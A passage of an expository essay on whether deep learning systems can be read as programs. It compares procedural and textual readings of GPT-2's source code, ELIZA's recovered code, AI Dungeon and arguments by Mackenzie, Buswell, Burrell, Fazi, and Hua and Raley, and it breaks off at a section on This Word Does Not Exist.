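# Can deep learning systems be read as programs? Procedural and textual readings of model code

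## What the code of a deep learning system consists of, and two ways to read it

Deep learning is a way of making software in which people write the form of a calculation and an automatic procedure called training sets most of the numbers in it. The calculation is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. A finished system therefore has both source code, the files people wrote to define the network, train it, run it and connect it to users, and weights, which were set by training rather than written by people.

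Scholars disagree about whether such a system can be read as a program, and much depends on which part of it one reads. The sociologist Adrian Mackenzie argued in 2017 that what these systems learn cannot be read that way, either as a text or as a procedure. Hua and Raley, a computer scientist and a scholar of English, conceded much of the point about procedure in *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) but held that the source code is still readable as text. Researchers who take trained networks apart hold that the weights are themselves a program in an unfamiliar notation, which patient work can recover.

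### The parts of a system

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because its code is public and short. Hua and Raley describe a source folder of five Python files. The file model.py defines the network by specifying which operations happen, in what order, and on what arrays of numbers. The file encoder.py cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each with a number, and later turns the network's output numbers back into text. The file sample.py produces a passage by running the network repeatedly. Users run the other two files directly. One takes a prompt and prints a continuation, and the other prints text without a prompt.

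GPT-2's weights, not these files, contain what it learned from its training text. The weights are numbers, about 124 million of them in the smallest version, and the user has to download them separately. Hua and Raley compare studying GPT-2 without its weights to digging up a machine that has no energy source.

The five files also don't train anything. Training code is easier to study in a much smaller program, *microgpt*. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it to fit a miniature of the same kind of model into 200 lines of Python, with the data loading, tokenizer, network, training loop and text generation loop all in one file. According to the teaching page *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, the data are some 32,000 names, and the vocabulary is the 26 letters plus one marker. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy writes. That is fair as a remark about the algorithm, but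 a product also needs application code, which takes in what users type, filters or reshapes the model's output, and decides what users see. Such code turned GPT-2 into, among other things, the text adventure game AI Dungeon.

The parts of a deep learning system are the model definition, the training script, the training data, the weights, the sampling code and the application code. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition*, uses "model" to mean the architecture, the parameters (including the weights) and the code that runs them. In everyday usage, people often say "the model" when they mean only the weights.

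### How training sets the weights

Running a network on an input is called a forward pass. In GPT-2, the encoder turns the text so far into numbers, and the operations in model.py combine those numbers with the weights, layer by layer. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which has 50,257 tokens in the smallest version. The sampling code draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

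Training runs the same forward pass on examples for which the script already has the right answer, and it measures the error with a single number, the loss. For a language model, the right answer is the token that came next in the training text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. The script then computes a slope for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and moves each weight a short way against its slope.

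new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

The learning rate is a small number that a person picks. This update rule is called gradient descent. Training applies it a great many times, and no one chooses the value of any particular weight. Working systems refine the rule but keep the same principle. For example, microgpt uses Adam, which scales each weight's step based on that weight's past slopes. A training run is one execution of the training script on a dataset, and it produces one set of weights. The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, and a number called the random seed determines them.

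### One line of code, two programs

A network with a single unit is enough to show why this matters to a reader. Suppose the unit takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, and its source code is one line:

`output = 1 if w1*x1 + w2*x2 + b > 0 else 0`

The weights are w1, w2 and b. With the values (1, 1, −1.5), the line computes AND, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. With (1, 1, −0.5), it computes OR, so the output is 1 if at least one input is 1.

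| x1 | x2 | Sum with b = −1.5 | Output (AND) | Sum with b = −0.5 | Output (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Gradient descent can change the unit from one behaviour to the other. A hard jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so training uses a smooth curve instead, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum and p the probability that the answer is 1. With the logarithmic loss, the slope of the loss with respect to z is p minus the right answer. Multiplying this by x1 gives the slope for w1, by x2 the slope for w2, and by 1 the slope for b.

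Two updates are enough to change the unit from computing AND to computing OR. The first uses the inputs (1, 0), for which the right answer is 1. With the AND weights, the sum is −0.5, p is 0.378 and the slope is −0.622. At a learning rate of 0.5, w1 rises to 1.311 and b to −1.189, while w2 does not change because its input was 0. The unit now outputs 1 for (1, 0) but still 0 for (0, 1), so it copies x1. The second update uses (0, 1), for which the right answer is also 1. This time p is 0.453, w2 rises to 1.274 and b to −0.915, and the unit computes OR. The source line has not changed. The final weights, roughly (1.31, 1.27, −0.92), differ from the OR weights in the table but produce the same behaviour.

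The source line does rule out some functions. No choice of weights will make it compute "one or the other but not both", because that would require w1 + b and w2 + b to be above zero while b and w1 + w2 + b are not, and these conditions contradict each other. The line can compute fourteen of the sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs. A reader can work this out from the source code alone, but needs the weights to learn which of the fourteen the line computes.

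### Procedural and textual reading

Procedural reading means following code step by step to work out what the system will do. Filling in the table above was a small procedural reading. Textual reading means interpreting code as a written document, using its names, comments, default settings, structure and history to understand the purposes and assumptions behind it.

Scholars practice textual reading in critical code studies, a field that the humanities scholar Mark Marino proposed in 2006. Marino and Douglass (2023), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on the field, define it as the use of humanities methods to interpret the "extra-functional significance" of source code. By "extra" they mean that this significance grows out of what the code does rather than being separate from it, so a reader needs some understanding of what the code does to say what it means. They also use "text"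 to mean a cultural object, not just a collection of words and symbols.

In the introduction to *Critical Code Studies*, Marino (2020) imagines two applicants for a programming job, each of whom must write a function that scrambles the letters of a word. One writes a loop that swaps the letters position by position. The other uses a single line that calls a sorting routine with a random result in place of a comparison. Marino points out that although the task is the same, an employer may find one applicant careful or pedestrian and the other clever or a show-off. The point holds even though the functions are not quite equivalent. Neither makes every arrangement equally likely, and their probabilities differ for words of three or more letters. Someone tracing the code could notice this difference, which someone reading for style might miss.

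Marino also gives a real cautionary example. In 2009 someone leaked emails and code from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. One file adjusted tree-ring data by a list of unexplained numbers, with a comment above them about "a very artificial correction" and another beside them that read "fudge factor". Opponents of climate science took the comments for a confession. The code did alter the data, but according to Marino, the programmer had put the numbers in as a placeholder while the team investigated why tree-ring density had stopped tracking temperature, and he replaced them with something more systematic the same year.

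Arakawa (2026), in the essay *Verificational Reading*, proposes a different standard for each kind of reading. Readers judge an interpretation by whether it persuades them, whereas a tracing ends in a claim about behaviour that can be checked by running the code. Arakawa, who makes art out of code, gives the example of a smart contract, a program that holds and moves money on a blockchain. A reader can interpret what the contract's design assumes about trust and authority, or trace whether it lowers a customer's balance before or after it pays out. If it pays out first, the recipient's own program may be able to call back in and withdraw again before the balance drops. A test that makes those calls shows whether this can happen. The test works regardless of who wrote the contract, which Arakawa thinks matters more now that language models write code and it is unclear whose intentions a reader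 would be asking about.

Arakawa's name for this is verificational reading. It is procedural reading with a hypothesis at the start and a test at the end.

The two standards differ less in practice than in principle. Arakawa concedes that the two operations are intertwined in practice and that interpretation often helps a reader decide what to test. Evidence can also count against an interpretation that persuades people. The fudge-factor reading persuaded a great many people, but the programmer's other writings and later code contradicted it. Execution also has a limit when a program involves chance. Arakawa's code poem DeepSea descends through up to 700 levels and, from level 100 down, has a 1 in 600 chance of producing a coelacanth at each level. By tracing the code, a reader can calculate that the chance of finding the fish on any one descent is about 63 percent. A single run cannot confirm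 that figure, but a few thousand runs can.

### Both readings at work on ELIZA

ELIZA, the conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, is an ordinary program with no trained weights, and a group of scholars and programmers has read it both ways. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described the method without printing the code. ELIZA scans the user's sentence for a keyword, matches the sentence against a template and rebuilds the pieces into a reply, so that "It seems that you hate me" can come back as "What makes you think I hate you". The keywords and templates are in a separate script, the famous one being DOCTOR, which imitates a psychotherapist. The code was missing until 2021, when a printout of 411 lines in an obscure language, MAD-SLIP, turned up in Weizenbaum's papers.

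One textual question is what ELIZA was for. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, and that it became famous as a chatbot by accident. Part of the evidence is the title of the 1966 paper, which presents a program "for the study of" such communication. The recovered code offers some support. In *Reading ELIZA*, Marino and Berry (2024) describe a routine named CHANGE, missing from almost all later copies of ELIZA, that lets the user stop a conversation, edit the script and carry on. The routine suits a research tool better than a program meant to amuse, but a programmer might also have written it just to debug scripts quickly, and running the program would not show which motive was the real one.

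The code does settle other points. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA brings up an earlier remark when "a certain counting mechanism is in a particular state", but he didn't explain the mechanism. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, identifies it as a counter, LIMIT, that cycles from 1 to 4. When the counter is at 4 and the user's sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA returns the oldest stored remark, if there is one. The programmer Anthony Hay, in *A Certain Counting Mechanism*, corrects Weizenbaum's description of how ELIZA chooses a template for storing a remark. Weizenbaum called the choice random, but the source code calculates it from the last word the user typed.

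Then there is the undocumented delimiter. According to the 1966 paper, a comma or a full stop marks the end of a phrase, and once ELIZA has found a keyword it discards everything after the next such mark. In the paper's sample conversation, one of the user's lines begins "You are not very aggressive but I think" and runs on for seven more words without a comma. ELIZA answers "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE". Under the published rules the reply should have dragged the rest of the sentence along with it, so something must have cut the sentence at "but". Marino and Berry's group noticed this partly by reading code, script and dialogue side by side, and partly by running a modern re-creation of ELIZA on the published conversation and finding that two delimiters were not enough. The recovered source has the missing one:

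`W'R WORD .E. $.$ .OR. WORD .E. $,$ .OR. WORD .E. $BUT$`

W'R abbreviates WHENEVER, .E. means "equals", and the dollar signs enclose pieces of text. Arakawa cites the discovery as a case of verification within a self-described interpretive project. The source line matters because the dialogue alone is weak evidence, since the group also found copies of it with handwritten edits, which suggest that Weizenbaum polished the transcript before he published it.

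Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), in *ELIZA Reanimated*, could not tell from reading the printout whether the program worked. They could see that several functions described in the 1966 paper were absent, but the rest of the code might have been full of bugs. They transcribed ELIZA and its supporting code, about 2,600 lines in all, and ran it on an emulator of the original IBM computer on 21 December 2024. With the published script, it reproduced the 1966 conversation in all but two places, where the script relies on functions this version lacks. It also crashed on sentences containing a number, such as "you are 999 today", a fault the team thinks they would have been unlikely to find by reading the code. Running the program also corrected a detail in Marino and Berry's account, which has the user enter the editing feature by typing an asterisk. In the running program, a plus sign opens the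 feature, and an asterisk lets the user add a single rule without leaving the conversation. These results call for some caution because the team had to infer and write a few missing routines, though by their count 96 percent of the code that ran was as found.

Weizenbaum insisted in 1966 that a script "is data" and not part of the program. A year later, in a passage that Shrager quotes, he acknowledged that from one point of view the script is the program and ELIZA is only its interpreter. In a deep learning system, the source code applies the weights roughly as ELIZA applies a script, and the weights can be called data or program about as reasonably as the script can. But the DOCTOR script is made of English phrases that Weizenbaum chose, and a patient reader can both interpret and trace it, whereas the weights of even the smallest GPT-2 are 124 million numbers produced by gradient descent.

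## The case that trained systems cannot be read as programs

The best-known denial that a trained system can be read the way people read ELIZA is in Mackenzie's book *Machine Learners* (2017). Mackenzie uses the term "machine learners" for both the software that learns from data and the people who work with it, and he set out to become one. Klausner's review describes him combing through manuals and tutorials and using machine learning methods to analyse the scientific literature on machine learning. The book is full of code, equations and plots, so his denial comes from close work with this kind of code.

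Hua and Raley quote Mackenzie's argument that code alone "cannot fully diagram" how machine learners make programs or combine knowledge with data. Mackenzie finds it hard to locate in program code what separates a game console from AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. He also argues that the writing machine learners perform "cannot be read textually or procedurally as programs might be read", because learning is "far from homogenous, stable, or automatic in practice".

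Mackenzie thus rules out both kinds of reading, tracing and interpretation. Klausner's review gives one ground for this position, reporting that the book describes machine learners as "a-signifying". The term comes from the philosophers Deleuze and Guattari, and here it means that machine learners carry no meaning in themselves and produce ideas only by bringing separate fields into relation. If that is right, a textual reader has very little to interpret in a file of weights, because it has no comments or chosen names and nobody picked one wording over another.

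A few pages later, Mackenzie describes human-written source code quite differently, calling standard machine learning code "familiar, generic programming" that is "hardly ever hermetically opaque". In its strongest form, then, his position is that the source code is easy to read but readers learn little from it, since much the same lines could serve a spam filter or a Go-playing program. The two systems differ in the part produced by training.

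His position is stronger than the reason he gives for it, which is that learning is not homogeneous, automatic or fully stable. Those claims are true. In *Prolegomenon to a Media Theory of Machine Learning*, Berry lists fifteen kinds of algorithm called learning and notes that many systems still need "engineer-artisans" to tune them by hand. Repeated training runs of the same code can also give different results. But people write ordinary software by trial and error too, in many styles, and readers can still trace the finished program. The untidy history of a trained system is a good reason to think that the source files leave things out, but not much of a reason to think that the finished weights are unreadable.

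### Three claims that often run together

The claim that a trained system cannot be read as a program can mean at least three things. The omission claim is that the source code does not specify the behaviour, so a person could understand every line and still not know what the trained system does. The scale claim is that the weights determine the behaviour, but there are too many of them for anyone to follow. The meaning claim, the strongest of the three, is that even a reader with unlimited time would find no steps in the weights that correspond to anything people have concepts for.

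Any of these claims can be true without the others. Only the omission claim applies to the one-line AND/OR unit, since anyone can work through its three weights and the result has a name. A conventional payroll system with a million lines of code has only the problem of scale. A cryptographic hash function, a short hand-written routine that scrambles a file into a fixed-length fingerprint, comes close to having only the problem of meaning. Its source is complete and a patient person can trace it with pencil and paper, but the intermediate numbers don't stand for anything that anyone has a word for.

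The claims also differ in what a reader can do about them. If the source code omits what the reader needs, the reader can examine the weights instead. Scale is a reason to build tools. If the meaning claim is true, no tool will help, because the weights have no meaning to find.

### Where the important part went

Berry, who later worked on ELIZA's code with Marino, adapts Spinoza's distinction between nature as it produces things and nature as the things produced. He calls the active part of a system, which works mostly during training, "compute-computing." The result is "compute-computed," a network that can match patterns but cannot by itself produce another network. Berry compares the system to an onion. The outer layers are conventional code, and they build an inner software machine whose contents no programmer had to translate into formal data structures. Someone who reads only the outer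 layers reads the instructions for making the inner machine and misses its contents.

Buswell's *The Epistemology of Code in the Age of Machine Learning* (2022) traces the history of omission in code, beginning with an ideal that he dates to the years after 1930. Code was supposed to constitute a process, not just describe it, which is why programmers say that code "implements" an algorithm rather than "expresses" one. Under this ideal, the text of the code must contain everything essential to the process.

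A running program changes while its text stays the same. Buswell calls the changing part "state". It includes the variables that control the program, the machine's record of which instruction it has reached, and its list of unfinished function calls. He argues that programmers preserved the ideal of a complete text by treating all of this as incidental.

He finds the move in some of the earliest computer designs. In 1945 John von Neumann's draft for a machine called the EDVAC had no instruction for choosing between two paths. The program would compare two numbers, select one of two other numbers according to the result, and write it into one of its own jump instructions. A printout would therefore show a text that the machine was going to alter. The EDSAC of 1949 had a conditional jump, which sent the machine to a given address if the last result was not negative. The text now stayed as written,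 while a number inside the machine changed to mark its place. Later programming languages hid the addresses too. Fortran used labels, and ALGOL let programmers group instructions into blocks, so that the layout of the text showed which instructions belonged to which condition.

None of this removed the dependence on state. Buswell shows this with two small programs by Edsger Dijkstra, the computer scientist who campaigned for clearly structured code. Both start with j at 0 and `equal` set to true, and check whether two lists, X and Y, of length N are the same. Each takes one line in Python.

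`for j in range(N): equal = (X[j] == Y[j]) and equal`

`while equal and j < N: equal = (X[j] == Y[j]); j += 1`

Given the lists 3, 5, 7, 9 and 3, 4, 7, 9, the upper program makes four comparisons, and `equal` stays false after the second pair. The lower program stops after two comparisons, which is quicker, but it is harder to see why it is correct. The instruction that sets `equal` seems, when read by itself, to record only the latest comparison. If the loop ran to the end, the matching 9s would set `equal` back to true and the answer would be wrong. The program works only because `equal` also controls whether the loop continues, and a reader has to follow the variable through the run to see this.

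With ordinary programs this is a manageable nuisance, but Buswell argues that optimisation makes it a crisis. An optimisation algorithm looks for the best solution by some measure, and he treats machine learning as one kind of optimisation. The code defines how a candidate solution moves towards the optimum, but he writes that it reveals nothing about the nature of the solution and little about how the solution relates to the code that produced it. So the part that programmers had classed as incidental now determines what the system does, while programming languages still treat it as incidental.

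This is a strong argument for omission, though it overstates in one place. The source does constrain the solution, since the AND/OR unit's one line rules out two functions before any training. "State" is also an awkward word for finished weights. Weights are state in the full sense during training, when they change at every step, but in a system like GPT-2 they then stay fixed while the program runs. They are closer to a table of constants than to Dijkstra's `equal`, so someone reading them does not have to track changes over time. But the table is enormous, and its values are unlabelled.

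Buswell does not support the meaning claim either, although he calls state an object "unavailable to knowledge". He is describing what a particular tradition of programming did to state, and he thinks the tradition could change. He sees two possible outcomes. In one, people develop a new kind of abstraction that helps them understand state, either as an unrecognisable form of code or as a separate way of thinking alongside code. In the other, people stop using code to express what they understand about a process and settle for the bare empirical knowledge that some program solved some problem. He allows that this might make room for other sorts of knowledge, but he fears it would be useful mainly to those who want to prevent understanding and resistance.

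That fear leads to his claim about responsibility. He thinks the most powerful organisations in computing benefit from the obscurity of state, because consequences seem to emerge from the system and not from anyone's decision. On his account, Facebook can say it is "not a publisher" only because its feed comes from hazy state built from user data and not from clearly written choices, and self-driving cars are thinkable only because state is hard to dissect in a courtroom. He cites no case or company document for either example, and the "only" in both is doubtful. A more modest version of the claim is sound, because people still choose the training data, the loss and when to release the system, and obscure weights make it harder to show which of those choices led to a given harm.

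### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Buswell also appeals to David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no optimisation algorithm does better than any other, or better than picking at random, when performance is averaged over all possible datasets. He infers that without prior knowledge of a problem, there is no reason to expect a solution that works now to keep working on new data. He then says it is "mathematically known" that code cannot be the essential part and state the inessential part.

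The AND/OR unit is small enough to check this reasoning directly. It has four possible inputs, so there are sixteen possible functions. If a learner is given the right outputs for any three inputs, exactly two of the sixteen functions fit them, and those two give different outputs for the fourth input. If all sixteen functions are equally likely, any learning method has a one in two chance of predicting the fourth output correctly.

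Suppose the answers for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 0, 1 and 1. The two functions that fit are OR, which gives 1 for (1, 1), and XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which gives 0. The unit cannot compute XOR, so once it fits the three examples it must predict 1 for (1, 1). That prediction is right half the time if all sixteen functions occur equally often, and every time if OR occurs and XOR never does.

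The theorem averages evenly over all possible datasets, but real data are not spread evenly across them. In photographs neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, and in English some words rarely follow others. Buswell concedes this when he writes that working algorithms are "not in fact global but particular". The concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, because it leaves only the claim that an algorithm has to suit its data. Part of that fit may be in the source code, where a reader can find it, as it is in the unit's one line. The theorem is also about how well algorithms perform, not whether a person can understand the solutions they find, so it cannot support the scale claim or the meaning claim.

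### Burrell's spam filter

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the information scholar Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity, which Fazi (2020) sets out in *Beyond Human*. First, companies and states keep algorithms secret to protect an advantage. Second, most people lack the specialised training needed to read code. Third, the "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" that characterises machine learning does not match "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

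Publication can end secrecy and education can reduce illiteracy, but neither reduces the mismatch. It remains in GPT-2, even though the model's code and weights are public and many people can read Python.

Burrell illustrates this mismatch by examining the code of a model that filters spam. Hua and Raley call this an "audit" and report her conclusion that trying to understand why the filter classified a message as it did imposes "a process of human interpretive reasoning on a mathematical process of statistical optimization". The filter contains only the numbers that worked best in training, not the rationale a person is looking for.

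Suppose a filter gives each word in a message a weight, adds up the weights and flags the message if the total is above 1. It receives "Please visit our site to claim your prize".

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| prize | 0.5 |
| claim | 0.3 |
| visit | 0.2 |
| our | 0.2 |
| please | 0.1 |
| all others | 0 |

The total is 1.3, so the filter flags the message. Deleting "prize" lowers the score to 0.8, which is below the threshold, but deleting "visit" and "our" instead lowers it to 0.9, which is also below. A message consisting only of the word "prize" would get through. Most people would still say that the filter flagged the message because it offers a prize. That explanation picks out one number in a sum because it matches an idea people already have about spam. The word "our" got its weight from how often it appeared in the spam and ordinary mail that the filter trained on, not because anyone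 decided it was suspicious.

The example has so few numbers that scale plays no part in this, and anyone can state the procedure exactly: add the weights and compare the total with 1. So the example supports only a mild form of the meaning claim, that people can describe the steps but the steps are not reasons of the kind that people give each other. This matters more to someone who wants to know why their email disappeared than to an engineer who wants to predict which emails will disappear next.

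Burrell's phrase "high-dimensionality" again raises the problem of scale. The smallest GPT-2 uses nearly all of its 124 million weights to produce each token. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need almost four years to work out a single token. Scale alone limits what unaided people can work through, but the calculation may still have parts that someone could summarise, as a programmer summarises a thousand lines of code by saying that they sort a list.

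### Abstractions that need not match ours

Fazi, a philosopher of computation, argues that for deep learning such a summary may not exist. Suppose someone asks why AlphaGo made a certain move and gets a printout of its weighted connections and what each layer passed to the next. People could not easily perform that calculation, but Fazi adds that even if they could, a rendering of it would hardly count as understanding. Fazi is therefore defending the meaning claim rather than the scale claim.

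The argument starts from how a network forms representations, the intermediate descriptions of its input that it builds layer by layer. A person trying to recognise a handwritten zero might look for an upright oval. On Fazi's account, a network trained on thousands of scans detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels, stored as grids of numbers, and builds from them features that no programmer would or could have thought of. AlphaGo learned from the moves of past players, but its successor AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played only against itself, so its training examples as well as its features came from outside human knowledge.

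Fazi calls the resulting gap incommensurability. In Greek mathematics, two lengths are incommensurable if no unit, however small, measures both exactly, as with the side and the diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each applied the word to rival scientific theories that lack a shared vocabulary. Fazi's version is more radical, because it holds that communicating an abstraction requires some shared experience, and that people and computing machines have none. Projects in explainable AI, such as the one run by the US defence research agency DARPA, aim to translate a network's abstractions into terms that people can use. Fazi warns that opening the black box may reveal that "there is nothing to translate or to render".

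This is the only argument here that fully supports the meaning claim, and it has gaps. Shared experience is not obviously necessary for explaining a mechanism, which involves finding its parts and saying what each does. Biologists know how a bat locates a moth by its echoes, though none of them has experienced echolocation. Fazi also takes from Kuhn the idea that a term with no equivalent in another language can still be open to interpretation. People might then be able to learn to describe a network's features even if no human names for them exist yet.

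The case also slides from the claim that no one can write the weights by hand to the claim that no one can understand them. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* accepts that no one will ever write them by hand, but traces how "can't author quietly became can't understand" over decades of writing about neural networks, from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1988 to Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about "giant inscrutable matrices". Fazi's zero is an example. Even if no programmer could have invented the features beforehand, people may still be able to recognise them afterwards, just as a reader can follow a proof they could never have found.

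Fazi qualifies the argument. She says that no adequate human representations exist "at present", acknowledges that deep networks often sit inside conventional software whose overall strategy is known, and ends with an open question about whether explanation is possible. But she does not examine any particular network's weights. The examples of the zero and AlphaGo Zero show that a system can train without human concepts and perform very well, but not which concepts, if any, it ended up with. Finding that out requires reverse engineering the trained network by opening it and testing what its parts do.

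## The case that source code can still be read as text

Hua and Raley had questioned in earlier work whether critical code studies could do much with a language model such as GPT-2. When they returned to the question for a special journal issue on the field, they based their case on the code that people wrote, which doesn't need to be reverse engineered. They grant that deep learning code may be "challenging to read procedurally" in the way a critic would read JavaScript, but argue that people can still read it as text, apart from its "operations and mathematical foundations".

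Hua and Raley and Mackenzie could both be right, because they are discussing different kinds of writing. Mackenzie denied that anyone can read the writing that machine learners perform, which most naturally means what training produces, while Hua and Raley discuss the code that programmers write. They do disagree about whether that code deserves close attention. Scholars of AI have mostly studied the model as a mathematical object made of vectors and matrices, but Hua and Raley argue that one mathematical model can have many implementations, each involving design choices and biases that the formulas leave out.

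### What they concede about procedure

The concession is mainly about model.py, the file that defines GPT-2's network. A reader cannot run it in their head, because it works on huge arrays of numbers and its output depends on the weights it loads. It also relies on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, whose specialised functions replace the plain loops that a beginner would recognise. OpenAI's programmers could have written the file with more loops and simpler data structures, but the model would have taken much longer to train and run.

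Hua and Raley's sample is the line that computes GELU, a curve that lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. In mathematical notation it is:

GELU(x) ≈ ½x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, turns an input of 1 into about 0.84 and an input of −1 into about −0.16. Anyone with a calculator can trace this. In the file, the formula is one line of Python full of calls to two libraries, and Hua and Raley are right that it is easier to understand on paper. Tracing every calculation is harder because GPT-2 applies the line to thousands of numbers in every layer for every token.

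The main loop of `interactive_conditional_samples.py` stores what the user types in a variable called `raw_text`, encodes it, passes it to the model, decodes the result and prints it. The function names are ordinary words such as `input`, `encode` and `print`. Hua and Raley concede that a reader can, to a certain extent, imagine this file executing. That is a procedural reading, so their concession leaves some of the source code open to both procedural and textual readings. They read code in both ways more often than their slogan about reading it apart from its operations would suggest.

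### Core and ancillary code

Hua and Raley found no common way to separate the code specific to deep learning from the code around it, so they proposed their own. Core code, such as GPT-2's model.py, defines the model and computes its predictions. Ancillary code is the surrounding code that ordinary developers can replace. The network can make the same predictions without the two scripts that users run, and most people who copied GPT-2's code replaced those scripts with their own interface.

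Hua and Raley call it an open question whether code like the other two files, encoder.py and sample.py, belongs to the model. If the test is whether the code can be replaced, the answer differs between the two. A developer can change how sample.py draws the next token and still get sensible text. But a new encoder.py that gave the tokens different numbers would ruin the output, because training fitted the weights to the old numbering.

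The files' history fits the distinction fairly well. In the repository listing that Hua and Raley reproduce, model.py, which defines GPT-2's network, still dates from the first commit (the first saved version). The latest change to sample.py and the two user scripts, from August 2019, added nucleus sampling, which draws the next token only from the most likely candidates. OpenAI could make this change without editing model.py.

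Ancillary code can also run before the model does. Hua and Raley count the web scraper that gathered GPT-2's training text as ancillary code, since someone had to decide which pages it would collect. But they focus mostly on what happens after a prediction.

They choose ancillary code partly because it is closer to human language, but their better reason is that it gives numbers a meaning. They imagine a program that classifies tumours and outputs 0 or 1. Neither number means anything to a patient until other code assigns it to "benign" or "malignant". Core code mostly transcribes mathematics, so the programmer chooses little beyond the framework and the language. Ancillary code can do almost anything with the output, and the same construct can matter more or less depending on its context. For example, a loop that publishes disinformation without stopping matters more than a trivial one that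 prints the numbers from one to ten.

### Zero as a limit

Hua and Raley found no jokes or cultural references in GPT-2's ancillary code, and hardly any trace of an author apart from the occasional typing error. One of those errors is in the line that interests them most. The script generate_unconditional_samples.py, which prints text without a prompt, has a setting, `nsamples`, for the number of passages to produce. According to a docstring (an explanatory note inside a Python function), if the number is 0 the program "continues to generate samples indefinately".

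The loop that carries this out is a single line:

`while nsamples == 0 or generated < nsamples:`

The program keeps going as long as either condition holds. Hua and Raley at first describe this backwards, writing that GPT-2 continues unless the count has passed the limit or the limit is zero. In the next sentence, they correctly write that when `nsamples` is zero, the program runs until someone interrupts it, the memory fills up or the power fails. They add that Python does not limit the size of integers, so the counter cannot overflow and stop the loop.

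They find it ironic that a limit of zero permits infinite production, and they think the line shows where human action affects the machine or fails to. The user only starts the machine and lets it run. They conclude that people's dealings with machine learning systems "cannot and should not take this form".

The code supports some of this, including a stronger version of one point. Hua and Raley write that the developers designed a way around a prescribed limit, but zero is the default, so a user who sets nothing has no limit to get around. The irony, however, is mostly a programming convention. According to the same docstring, a few lines down, setting `top_k` to 0, also its default, means "no restrictions" on which tokens the program may draw. The other script doesn't follow this convention. It repeats its sampling step `nsamples // batch_size` times, so a value of zero would produce no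 text.

This line is not enough to support the conclusion about how people should deal with machines. A researcher collecting thousands of samples would want an endless stream and stop it by hand. The setting shows that OpenAI's programmers thought someone might want unlimited text, but it is little evidence of what they thought about human control.

Tracing the loop also shows that `batch_size` can change how many passages the program prints, an effect not mentioned in the docstring or by Hua and Raley. The setting fixes how many passages the program generates at once, and according to the docstring it "only affects speed/memory". But the program adds the whole batch size to its counter each time it prints a single passage. If a user asks for eight passages in batches of two, the counter goes to 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the program stops after four passages. The default batch size is 1, so most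 users would never notice. Anyone interested in how far people control the program might care about this more than about the zero, because here the user asks for one number of passages and gets another.

Hua and Raley then turn to the interactive script, which lets the user type an opening for GPT-2 to continue. They find this a thin sort of collaboration and prefer to speak of input and output rather than partnership, because each prompt is used once and the program does not pass earlier exchanges to the model. Their reading holds up well, since it follows directly from what the loop sends to the model.

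They also trace how the model's output is converted back into words. This step is a simple lookup in a dictionary file, where 1716 stands for "become" and 1718 for "took".

### Commands and bad words in AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon began as a college hackathon project. Its developers fine-tuned GPT-2, changing its weights by training it further on choose-your-own-adventure stories. They also replaced OpenAI's two scripts with a file called play.py, which prints a title screen, waits for the player to type an action and passes the action to GPT-2 through two further layers of code. One layer tidies the output by cutting off trailing sentences, turning the narration into the second person and moving full stops outside quotation marks. The other stores what the player and the model have written so far as a story.

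Hua and Raley are most interested in three commands. "Remember" saves a fact, such as that the dragon is an old friend, and the game feeds it to GPT-2 at every later step. "Revert" takes the story back to an earlier point. "Alter" lets the player rewrite what the model has just produced, and the story continues from the edited text. The code behind these commands is basic. A series of if-statements checks which command the player typed, and "revert" just lowers a number that marks the current place in the stored story.

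Hua and Raley's best evidence is the commands, which changed what a player could do with GPT-2. Someone who knows a little Python can find them, understand them and write more. Hua and Raley call the result true collaboration, which somewhat overstates it, because the model learns nothing from a correction and only receives different text to continue. But their claim about control is sound, and it rests as much on tracing what each command does as on the command's suggestive name.

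The game also has a profanity filter. Unless the player turns off the "censorship" setting, the game checks GPT-2's output against a list of 114 words and replaces any match with asterisks. Hua and Raley call the list subjective and the find-and-replace method blunt, and both descriptions are fair. A filter that matches spelling will catch a mild oath but miss a threat in polite English. They are less reliable on the contents of the list. One version of their article cites the absence of "goddamned" as a sign of arbitrariness, and another cites its presence. If either fact could support their interpretation, the word does little to test it.

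### The blacklist in This Word Does Not Exist

The website This Word Does Not Exist invents words and defines them. Thomas Dimson made it in 2020 by fine-tuning GPT-2 on dictionary entries. In the training data, he put markers between each entry's word, part of speech, definition and usage example. The model learned to produce text with the same markers, and a pattern-matching step then split the text at the markers and put each part in its place on the page.

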